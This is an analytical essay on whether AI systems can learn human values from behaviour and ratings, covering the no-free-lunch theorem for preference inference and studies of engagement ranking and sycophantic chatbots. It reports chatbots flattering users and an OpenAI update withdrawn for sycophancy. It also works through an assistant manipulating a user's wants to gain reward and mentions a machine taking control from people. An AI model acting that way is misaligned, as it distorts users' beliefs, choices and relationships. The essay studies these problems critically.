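Spizzirri considers a similar reply, that designers can assume a normative framework and use data only to estimate the quantities in it, as in an assistance game. He answers that this "relocates" the is-ought gap without crossing it. Assistance games assume that a person's values take the form of a utility function, which ranks all outcomes on one scale by giving each a number. Spizzirri calls this assumption a normative commitment "disguised as a modeling choice". He also thinks it is false, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. In an assistance game, the machine can assign probabilities to different utility functions for Ana, but it cannot represent the possibility that she has none.

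Spizzirri is right that the normative premise has only moved, but this isn't a flaw in itself. Any valid argument for a substantive "ought" needs a normative premise, and it helps if people can see that premise and object to it. Also, assuming a utility function isn't always normative. When a psychologist uses one to predict what Ana will choose, the assumption is an ordinary hypothesis that may turn out false. It becomes normative when developers tell the assistant to maximise that function.

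Berlin's view is a more serious problem for that instruction. If there is no correct answer to how much sleep an evening's freedom is worth, an assistant that maximises a total of the two is using weights that somebody made up. Developers could score sleep and freedom separately, and rule out any option that does worse than another on both. But as Spizzirri points out, the system still has to act. The separate scores don't determine whether the assistant should play the episode at one in the morning or stop.

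Spizzirri's main claim is that the trouble starts when a specification stops responding to the process it governs, which he calls closure. In RLHF, for example, developers train a reward model, freeze it, and then train the language model against it. Repeating the process later with new data, he says, only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". He wants systems that can revise their objectives, and the concepts they use to interpret those objectives, through continuing contact with people. He doesn't conclude that developers should stop specifying objectives, and he thinks fixed specifications are often good enough for limited tools under outside supervision. He thinks they become dangerous in capable systems that act on their own.

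One of his examples shows why he includes concepts. Developers train an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. The assistant then becomes part of users' lives and wins their trust, partly because trusting users are easier to assist. Users now approve things they would once have refused. "Consent" could mean saying yes, or saying yes without being manipulated. The developers never had to separate these meanings and trained the assistant on the first, so new records of users saying yes wouldn't reveal the problem.

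This is a strong argument for continuing to revise objectives, and Dewey would have agreed with it. But revision doesn't supply the missing "ought", as Spizzirri accepts. When Ana complains about the assistant, her complaint is one more fact, and someone has to decide whether it is a reason to change the objective. Tay learned from the people it talked to, and they made it worse. Spizzirri could reply that Tay only picked up new things to say and never revised its concepts, and he requires an open system to resist manipulation. But to build in that resistance, developers need a way to distinguish correction from corruption, which is a normative distinction. How often an objective is revised doesn't determine whether it is justified.

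### What alignment researchers assume

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart and colleagues, offers evidence on how often researchers state the norms they rely on. The team read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They started with four influential papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those that dealt with values in more than a passing way. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, such as whether it defined "value" and whether it treated values as preferences or as principles.

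| What the papers do | Share of the 94 |
|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% |
| Treat preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Base values on principles | 9% |

91% of the papers also didn't specify whose values the system should follow. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes the same habit outside research, where most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that a system that matches people's preferences will also match their values.

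Some of the survey's figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues say that pairs of readers agreed about 85% of the time, but the agreement rates they list for individual questions average about 70%. Agreement was 86% for preferences and principles, 84% for utility maximisation, 75% for whether a paper defined values, and about 50% for whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The choice of papers also favours the result, because all four starting papers concern training systems on human preferences or building helpful assistants, and papers that cite them are more likely than others to use preferences.

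Researchers can optimise for preferences without believing, as Smart and colleagues argue they must at least do, that human values are individual, static and reducible to a single scale. An engineer can train a model to maximise a score because doing so makes the model more useful, while thinking that the score leaves out most of what people care about. But if she then calls the model "aligned with human values", she needs a premise that links the score to those values, and most of the 94 papers don't provide one. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a 2022 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, is more careful. It says that the model was aligned with the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with human values in any broader sense.

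## Can behaviour alone show what people want?

To claim that a model follows its raters' preferences, developers have to assume that the raters' choices reveal those preferences. They also have to make assumptions about the raters' planners, the processes that turn what people want into what they do. If raters click carelessly, or pick whichever answer is longer, their choices reveal something other than their preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a machine can't avoid such assumptions by working out the planner and the reward function together from behaviour alone.

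### Cake or fruit

Omar's canteen offers cake and fruit, and he takes cake every day. Three explanations fit his behaviour equally well, and the obvious one is that he likes cake better and takes what he likes.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | takes whatever has the highest reward |
| A perverse cake-hater | −1 | 0 | takes whatever has the lowest reward |
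| A man who wants nothing | 0 | 0 | takes cake out of habit, whatever the rewards |

Watching the cake-hater in other situations would not expose him. He will also pay extra for cake, cross town for it, and tell anyone who asks that he loves it, because all of this gets him more of what he hates. The man who wants nothing will do the same things out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann give their machine the best behavioural evidence possible, which is Omar's whole policy, meaning what he would do in every situation he could face. The machine can already predict him perfectly, so further observation can't teach it anything. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem says:

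For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Because π is then compatible with every reward function, Omar's lunches are compatible with his caring only about the number of pigeons in Lisbon, provided that he is bad enough at pursuing that goal. The theorem also establishes that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads the planner to produce that policy. So behaviour rules out only the planners that could never have produced it.

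Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding the same number to every reward, or doubling them all, changes neither the best choice nor the ranking of options, so this ambiguity is harmless. Two reward functions may also imply the same action in every situation we have seen, but we can often tell them apart by observing the person in new situations. That can't work for the three explanations of Omar, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation.

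### How wrong could a machine be?

Suppose a machine has to act for Omar without knowing his reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly it could do by regret, the difference between the most reward it could have got for him and what it did get. They apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

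Suppose rewards in the canteen range from −1 to 1, and the machine chooses Omar's dessert. The worst outcome is serving a dessert worth −1 when the other was worth 1, for a regret of 2. A machine that always serves cake risks this, and so does one that always serves fruit. If the machine tosses a coin, at worst it gets 0 on average when it could have had 1, for a regret of 1, half the maximum. So with no assumptions about Omar's planner, the machine gets its best guarantee by tossing the coin and ignoring all its data on his lunches.

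The bound describes the worst case, which may be unlikely. We would all consider the perverse cake-hater very unlikely, but to justify that judgement we have to say which planners are likely, and Omar's policy doesn't include that information.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann expected readers to propose the same remedy here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the bad explanations are among the simplest:

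1. Take the simplest explanation that fits Omar's behaviour, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function produces his policy, so a program for the explanation is nearly a program for the policy.
2. With the policy in hand, a little more code produces the man who wants nothing. His planner is "follow this policy" and his rewards are all zero.
3. A little code also produces a man who wants exactly what he does. He gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and his planner takes the highest immediate reward. Adding minus signs produces a man who does exactly what he hates.
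4. Each of these explanations is therefore, at most, slightly longer than the simplest one.

The assumption that people want exactly what they do doesn't account for mistakes. It can plausibly explain why someone eats cake, but applied to everything a person does, it implies that if Omar accidentally sends an email to the wrong person, he wanted to send it to them.

We can also reverse any explanation by flipping the sign of each reward and having the planner seek whatever it used to avoid. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few symbols. Those symbols can matter, because the usual way of turning length into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. But which of the two programs is shorter may depend on whether the programming language makes "highest" easier to write than "lowest", which has nothing to do with what Omar wants.

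Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would accept is much more complex than these, because it would have to specify each of Omar's biases and how strong it is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Even if it is false, the reasonable explanation would be no simpler than the bad ones. The proofs also require a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, though they would need to know the right answer already.

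Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If we count running time as well as length, the explanation in which Omar wants nothing still ranks among the simplest. The same happens if we consider only the reward function, because wanting nothing is the simplest reward function possible. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but a mixture of them could still meet the requirement, with Omar acting from habit in some situations and perversely in others.

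A reader's comment on *Reward learning summary*, a post about this line of research, proposes a better remedy. It gives more weight to planners that would do well with a randomly chosen reward function, on the grounds that such planners are more likely to exist. This counts heavily against the ideas that Omar is perverse or that he wants nothing, and somewhat against the idea that Ana is weak-willed, since a planner that gives in at one in the morning gets her less of what she wants. We would still have to decide how far to trust her competence.

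### Assuming a planner

Engineers usually avoid the theorem by assuming a planner, and this can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The trips alone couldn't rule out that drivers enjoy traffic jams and are bad at finding them, but it is safe to assume that drivers are mostly competent.

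Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine what we can learn from behaviour once we have assumed a planner. The common assumptions are that a person always takes the best option, or that they are "Boltzmann-rational", taking better options more often but making mistakes. Developers use the two-option version of the Boltzmann formula to turn raters' choices into scores. Under most such assumptions, several reward functions still fit the same behaviour.

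Skalse and Abate also ask how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred rewards become wrong. Suppose Ana asks for another episode on 73 nights out of 100. If we assume she is Boltzmann-rational, the episode is worth 0.99 more to her than going to bed. But many psychologists think people give disproportionate weight to whatever is immediate. If Ana does, sleep may be worth more to her than the episode, in which case the estimate is wrong even about which she prefers. Recording another thousand nights would make the assistant more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

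*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews how serious such errors can be. In 2022, Skalse and Abate showed that if the assumed planner is wrong, the inferred reward function almost always is too. A year later, Joey Hong and colleagues showed that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small mistake about the planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large mistake about the rewards. These results show what can happen. In experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, wrong planners led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the planners became more accurate. Better psychology should therefore help Ana's developers, but even a nearly correct account of her planner may leave them badly wrong about what she wants.

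People are also still finding out what they like. A film service may have to learn a user's taste while the user is still trying different genres, before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues including Stuart Russell (2026) compare two kinds of learner. One is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can find out which option such a person likes best, but can't in general learn anything more about their preferences. To prove this, the researchers consider someone who always picks the same option. This person could behave identically whether they value only that option or value all the options equally.

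The other is a learner who ends up Boltzmann-rational. Such a person keeps choosing lesser options in proportion to how good they are, so an observer can use these mistakes to work out the relative value of every option. If Omar takes fruit one day in four, we can estimate how much he likes it, but if he never takes it, we can't tell whether to offer it when the cake runs out. The result depends on knowing how error-prone the person is, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a Boltzmann-rational person must know the exact value of every option, which real people don't.

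### Learning from people whose rewards we know

Schwarzer and colleagues train a system to predict rewards from behaviour without assuming a planner. They give it examples of behaviour paired with the rewards the person was pursuing, much as engineers train a system to read handwriting from labelled samples. They prove that, given enough examples, the system makes the best possible guesses about the kind of behaviour it was trained on, even if that behaviour is clumsy or consists of gestures. The system came close to the maximum score on an earlier test of inferring rewards from flawed behaviour.

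This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the examples include the information that behaviour leaves out. The method also requires new people to behave like those in the examples. For a robot that fetches objects, researchers can supply the examples by telling people which object to point at. For Ana, they would need examples from nights when somebody already knew whether the viewer really wanted to sleep. They could use what viewers said the next morning, but the system would then learn to predict those statements. Treating them as the truth about what people wanted the night before is another assumption about planners.

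### Rabbits and emeralds

Quine had found a similar problem in language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example. A rabbit runs past, a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai", and one translator writes down "rabbit" while another writes "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts, so both translations fit everything the speaker says about rabbits. The translators could point to the ear, then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase they translate as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". They can test their translation of one expression only by relying on their translation of another, just as we can test a theory of Omar's wants only by relying on a theory of his planner.

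Noam Chomsky objected that translation is no different from physics, where evidence never singles out one theory either, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that rival translations would remain even after we settled on a complete theory of nature, and that there is therefore no fact about which is correct. His reply depends on his view that facts about meaning could only be facts about how speakers are disposed to behave.

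Quine thought translation worked well enough in practice because translators assume that speakers are sensible and notice things such as rabbits. Davidson made this "principle of charity" a condition of understanding anyone, because we have to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. The principle still leaves some choices open. If a woman calls emeralds blue, we can say that she uses "blue" to mean green, or that she is wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought nothing in the world decides between these interpretations, but he didn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He compared the interpretations to Fahrenheit and centigrade, two ways of describing the same temperature.

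The principle of charity rules out the perverse interpretation of Omar, since a man who expertly pursues what he hates makes no sense to us. It helps less with Ana, who makes equal sense as a woman who cares more about stories than about sleep and as one who can't stop once she has started. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales doesn't fit her case. Converting Fahrenheit to centigrade doesn't change how warmly anyone should dress, but an assistant that tries to satisfy Ana's wants would play the episode on the first interpretation and suggest bed on the second.

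### What does Karla believe?

Davidson and David Lewis hoped that decision theory would give interpreters a more exact method than charity. Decision theorists have proved that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, we can calculate from them how strongly the person believes and desires various things. In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) examine whether an ideal interpreter who knew every physical fact about a woman called Karla could use these theorems to deduce what she believes and wants. They assume that there is a fact about what she believes and wants.

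Both Davidson and Lewis relied on a theory by Richard Jeffrey, whose conditions are fairly undemanding. But in Jeffrey's theory, Karla's preferences fix only the product of how probable she thinks something is and how desirable she finds it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use the example of two pieces of good news, that it will snow in London and Karla's career will go well, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and her career will go well. These made-up figures show how two interpretations can give the same products:

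| | London: probability × desirability | Copenhagen: probability × desirability |
|---|---|---|
| One interpretation | 0.20 × 3.00 = 0.60 | 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.30 |
| Another interpretation | 0.50 × 1.20 = 0.60 | 0.45 × 0.67 = 0.30 |

On the upper line, Karla thinks the Copenhagen news is more likely to be true, and on the lower line, she thinks the London news is. No choice she could make would show which line is right.

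Other theories do fix a single answer, but only by making further assumptions. Leonard Savage's theory requires people to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one with the same result whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity, so it doesn't apply to ordinary people. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things a person believes more strongly, but the interpreter was supposed to discover those facts. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Someone might prefer to learn "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" rather than "if it's beef, there will be beer", but we can't offer anyone a choice that reveals this preference. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call the prospect of a successful theory bleak, but they don't claim that one is impossible.

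Armstrong and Mindermann's machine has trouble because Omar might be irrational. Karla is perfectly consistent, but her interpreter still can't separate her beliefs from her desires. So even if Ana's developers could assume she is rational, they wouldn't know whether she asks for another episode because she doesn't mind being tired or because she believes five hours' sleep is enough. In the second case, the assistant could help her just by telling her about sleep.

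### Is this Hume's gap?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of the is-ought problem. In their comparison, a person's behaviour is the "is" and their reward function is the "ought", and nobody can derive the second from the first without extra assumptions. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

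The opposing view is that Omar's liking for cake is as much a fact about him as his height. It is descriptive by Gillian Russell's test, so the theorem describes a gap between some facts and others. The missing assumptions can be factual too. "People are usually competent at getting what they want" is a claim about human minds that could be false. It doesn't become normative just because we can't derive it from Omar's behaviour.

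Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give some support for this view in an appendix, where they imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings and has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Different reasoning would lead her to the same call in each case. If we could see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, we could tell what she wanted. It may be very hard, though, to work out which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. Even if we knew everything about Alice's brain, Hume's gap would remain, because facts about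 her brain don't entail that anyone ought to help her win.

Defenders of the comparison with Hume can reply that some cases have no hidden fact to discover. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post by Armstrong, describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another, change back if the switch is pressed again, and shut off after many turns. Even though we can see everything inside this agent, we can't tell whether the switch changes what it wants or forces it to act against its wants. The post concludes that humans, like other agents, have no values until someone makes strong assumptions about their rationality. *Reward learning summary* likewise describes resolving the problems with our values as closer to defining them than to discovering them.

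The choice of description can matter a great deal. Suppose an assistant can leave Ana alone, which is worth 10 points to her, or give her a craving for very short, cheap videos. If the craving overrides what she really wants, the result is worth 2. If it counts as a new want of her own, the result is worth 100, because it is easy to satisfy. An assistant that gives the second description a probability of 10% expects 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 points from creating the craving, more than the 10 from leaving her alone, so it creates the craving. Armstrong and Mindermann set out the general form of this calculation and think it very plausible that a want that is easy enough to satisfy would lead to the same result. They add that a machine may also gain by taking control from a person who pursues her own wants badly.

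I would expect the agent with the buttons to be a poor guide to Omar, who has far more going on inside him.

Omar notices when the cake is stale, gives up on a café that has closed, and changes his order when he learns about an allergy. We can explain how these responses fit together by supposing that he likes cake, whereas we would have to list them one by one if we supposed that he wants nothing. This gives us good reason to think there is a fact about whether Omar likes cake, even though his behaviour doesn't entail it.

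Ana's case is harder, because her wants conflict. At eight she says she wants to be asleep by midnight, and at one she asks for another episode. We can describe her as wanting sleep but having a planner that favours whatever is immediate, or as wanting the episode and giving the answer that sounds respectable at eight. One restatement of the theorem in *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* is that no simple definition can distinguish a bias from a preference without relying on human judgement. Brain research may not resolve this either. In an exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested that even a perfect model of someone's brain would be no help without a rule for reading preferences off it. The model might show one process that responds to the story and another that responds to tomorrow's meeting, without showing which reflects what Ana really wants.

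If there is no further fact, developers have to choose a description, and their reasons depend on what they want it for. They can use either one to predict how much Ana will watch, without any normative premise. But to decide what the assistant should do for her, they need a reason to favour one. They might say that her wishes at eight count for more because she is rested then and still agrees with them the next day. That is a view about which of her wishes ought to guide the assistant, and Ana could reject it without being wrong about any fact.

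## Does giving people what they choose serve their interests?

Ana's developers might stop trying to find out what she really wants and give her whatever she picks. Philosophers disagree about whether getting what you want makes your life go better, but part of the question can be tested. Researchers can give one group the version of a product that users click on or rate highly, give another group a different version, and compare how the two groups fare. Several teams have recently run studies like this on social media and chatbots.

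### Posts that people click on

In early 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts for each user by predicting which ones the user would engage with, for example by replying, sharing, or lingering for two minutes. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent longer on the site with this ranking than with a list of the newest posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked whether people also wanted to see the posts that the ranking favoured, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected and hid the first ten posts in the engagement ranking, and the researchers downloaded the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then read both sets in random order and said for each post whether they wanted to see posts like it.

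Users rated posts ranked by predicted clicks higher overall than posts sorted by date, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small.) Users rated the political posts in the click-ranked list 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the date-sorted list. The click-ranked political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about the other political side.

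Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each user from the ten posts the user most wanted out of about twenty. These lists were less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from dropping posts by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users chose from only about twenty posts, half of them already selected for engagement, so the results can't show what people would choose from the whole of Twitter. Still, some users may sincerely want to see their opponents insulted. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile one, much of the hostility disappeared, but they chose that rule themselves rather than deriving it from the users' answers.

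It's also unclear how long the bad feeling lasts. Andrew Guess and colleagues measured attitudes up to three months into an experiment on the Facebook and Instagram rankings and found no significant effect on how people felt about the other party.

### Answers that flatter

"Sycophancy" is AI researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters did, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. Companies have since replaced most of those models, so the figure may be out of date, but the team also studied how people react to such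 answers.

In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who used the endorsing chatbot were about one point more convinced that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger among another 1,605 people who read advice about invented quarrels. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

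These experiments compare flattery with disapproval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was to blame for the quarrel, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't lead them to blame the other person more than one with the neutral chatbot did. Blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise, but this result suggests some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical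 chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled this measure exploratory in advance. They think the difference arose because people felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends and family, who then seemed less special.

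In a separate study, 500 people talked briefly with all three chatbots, without labels, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A developer that let its users decide would therefore have built the flattering chatbot, which left people slightly less satisfied with the company of others.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

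In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model it then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. Developers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. The new model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update because of the users' positive response.

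The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made matters worse. Because this is the company's early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, it's weaker evidence about causes than a randomised experiment would be. It's more useful as evidence of how companies make such decisions, since the testers had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

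### What a quick rating leaves out

Users click or give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings within seconds, and collecting this feedback takes almost no effort. The consequences of an answer may take weeks to appear, and the user may never connect them with the answer.

Suppose Ana's developers test the two replies from the RLHF example, one praising a tired user's stamina and the other warning her, on 100 people each. The praise gets a thumbs-up from 73 people and the warning from 55. A month later, 30 of those who got the praise are glad they got it, compared with 60 of those who got the warning. To learn how people felt a month later, the developers would have to track down all 200 and persuade them to answer, so they train the assistant on the thumbs-up ratings instead, and it learns to praise. Collecting a million more ratings wouldn't help, because none of them would include information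 about the later effects.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this pattern in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs or value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. Such conversations were rare. The most common severe kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

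They then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. But when there were signs that users had already acted or judged against their own values, ratings were far below average, often because the users regretted it. Some had sent a personal message that Claude wrote and later felt that "it wasn't me". Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, which makes sense because they thought it was true and had no reason to complain.

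An AI model classified the conversations, and it sometimes made mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. People's preference for answers with these problems doesn't always carry over into training, either. The team tested a scoring model of the kind developers use in RLHF on 360 prompts designed to elicit the problems. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make the problems much more or less common. This model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset people's preference for such answers.

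### Wants that change with use

So far we have treated people's wants as fixed, but using a product can change them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Everyone also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have done better without one.

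The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice. People with an expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, but were slightly less lonely and less dependent once the researchers adjusted for time. That adjustment may hide some of the voice's effect, since the voice probably made the conversations longer. Still, a product that people use for longer isn't necessarily worse for them.

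Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, provide stronger evidence, because they controlled how the chatbot behaved. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, claimed to have emotions and expressed personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version every weekday.

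After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to about four points. But people with the warmer versions were also sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having AI companions in future, by about six points each. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The warmer versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people talked to a chatbot only once, and its warmth made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companions a month later.

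Six points is a modest change, but it matters for training. If a company asks these people what they want from its next model, some will ask for a companion because using the previous model made them want one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe the problem mathematically in *Constructive Alignment*. Engineers usually treat a person's preferences as a fixed target outside the system. Kanwal and Tran include them in the situation the system acts on, along with the state of the world and the person's beliefs. The system's actions at one moment can then change all three at the next. The model therefore covers the earlier worry that Ana's assistant might succeed by making her easier to satisfy.

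Kanwal and Tran would still have a system try to improve people's wellbeing, but only within limits. It shouldn't set a person's urges against her deeper values or make her factual beliefs less accurate, and when it's unsure what she wants it should keep her options open. She should also approve of the result at the end. That last test is easy to pass if the system has changed the preferences she judges by, so they add a limit on influence. At each time t, we compare her expected preferences with the system, θ(t), to what they would have been under some baseline, θ₀(t), and require that

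the sum over t of the distance between θ(t) and θ₀(t) is no more than B

where B is the total influence we allow. (A second limit caps the distance at any one time.) Suppose we score Ana's craving for a late episode from 0 to 10 and use her old remote control as the baseline.

| | Old remote | Assistant that starts the next episode | Assistant that helps her wind down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
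| Month 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Month 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Total distance from baseline | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The limit rules out both assistants if B is 5 and allows both if B is 7. The limit measures how much Ana has changed, not whether the change was good for her. The rule about urges and deeper values would favour the assistant that helps her wind down, if sleep is among her deeper values. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of leaving people alone works badly for someone already addicted. They say their approach can't determine what a system should do "without further normative commitments about which changes should count as improvements".

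### Did anyone measure the right preferences?

A defender of preferences can accept all these results and blame the measurements. Clicks and quick ratings record what appeals to people at the moment, and their considered preferences may match their interests much better. Twitter's users said they didn't want the political posts that the engagement ranking showed them. The Claude users who noticed that they had acted against their values often regretted it. Kirk and colleagues' participants came to like the warm chatbots less and the cold ones more, so ratings from the fourth week would give a company less reason to build a warm chatbot than ratings from the first day.

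People also ask for something better than flattery when they can describe what they want in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of them, and no other value reached 25%. They meant different things by truthfulness, such as citing sources, relying on experts, or being willing to voice unpopular views. Many also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction people can't express by choosing between two answers. The instructions averaged only 40 words, so they aren't deeply considered preferences either, but few of the writers can have wanted an AI that flatters them.

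Even the popularity of flattery can fit this defence. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest", so they may have wanted honest advice and mistakenly thought they were getting it.

But that reply changes what developers have to find out. If people can't tell which adviser is honest, developers won't learn what serves people's interests by asking which adviser they prefer, even if they ask carefully. Developers would have to work out what people would choose if they understood the effects, which is closer to Railton's idea of a fully informed self than to ratings data. The wish for AI companions is even harder for the defence to explain, because it is a stated preference that people formed over a month, and it grew as their enjoyment declined.

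So the defence works best where people eventually notice how a choice has harmed them, and less well where the product has changed the beliefs or wants they would use to judge it. Researchers could test the defence more directly by telling people what three weeks of flattery tends to do and then letting them choose a chatbot again. If most of them switched, the original choice was a poor measure of what they wanted. If most still chose the flattering one, we would have to decide whether they were choosing badly or the researchers had overlooked something good about it.

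### Why call it harm?

Making that decision requires a view of what is good for people, and so does calling any of these results harmful.

| What researchers found | Why someone might not call it harm |
|---|---|
| People were less satisfied with their social contact. | They may have learned to expect more from their friends. |
| They were less willing to apologise. | Some people apologise too readily, and the main loser may be the other person. |
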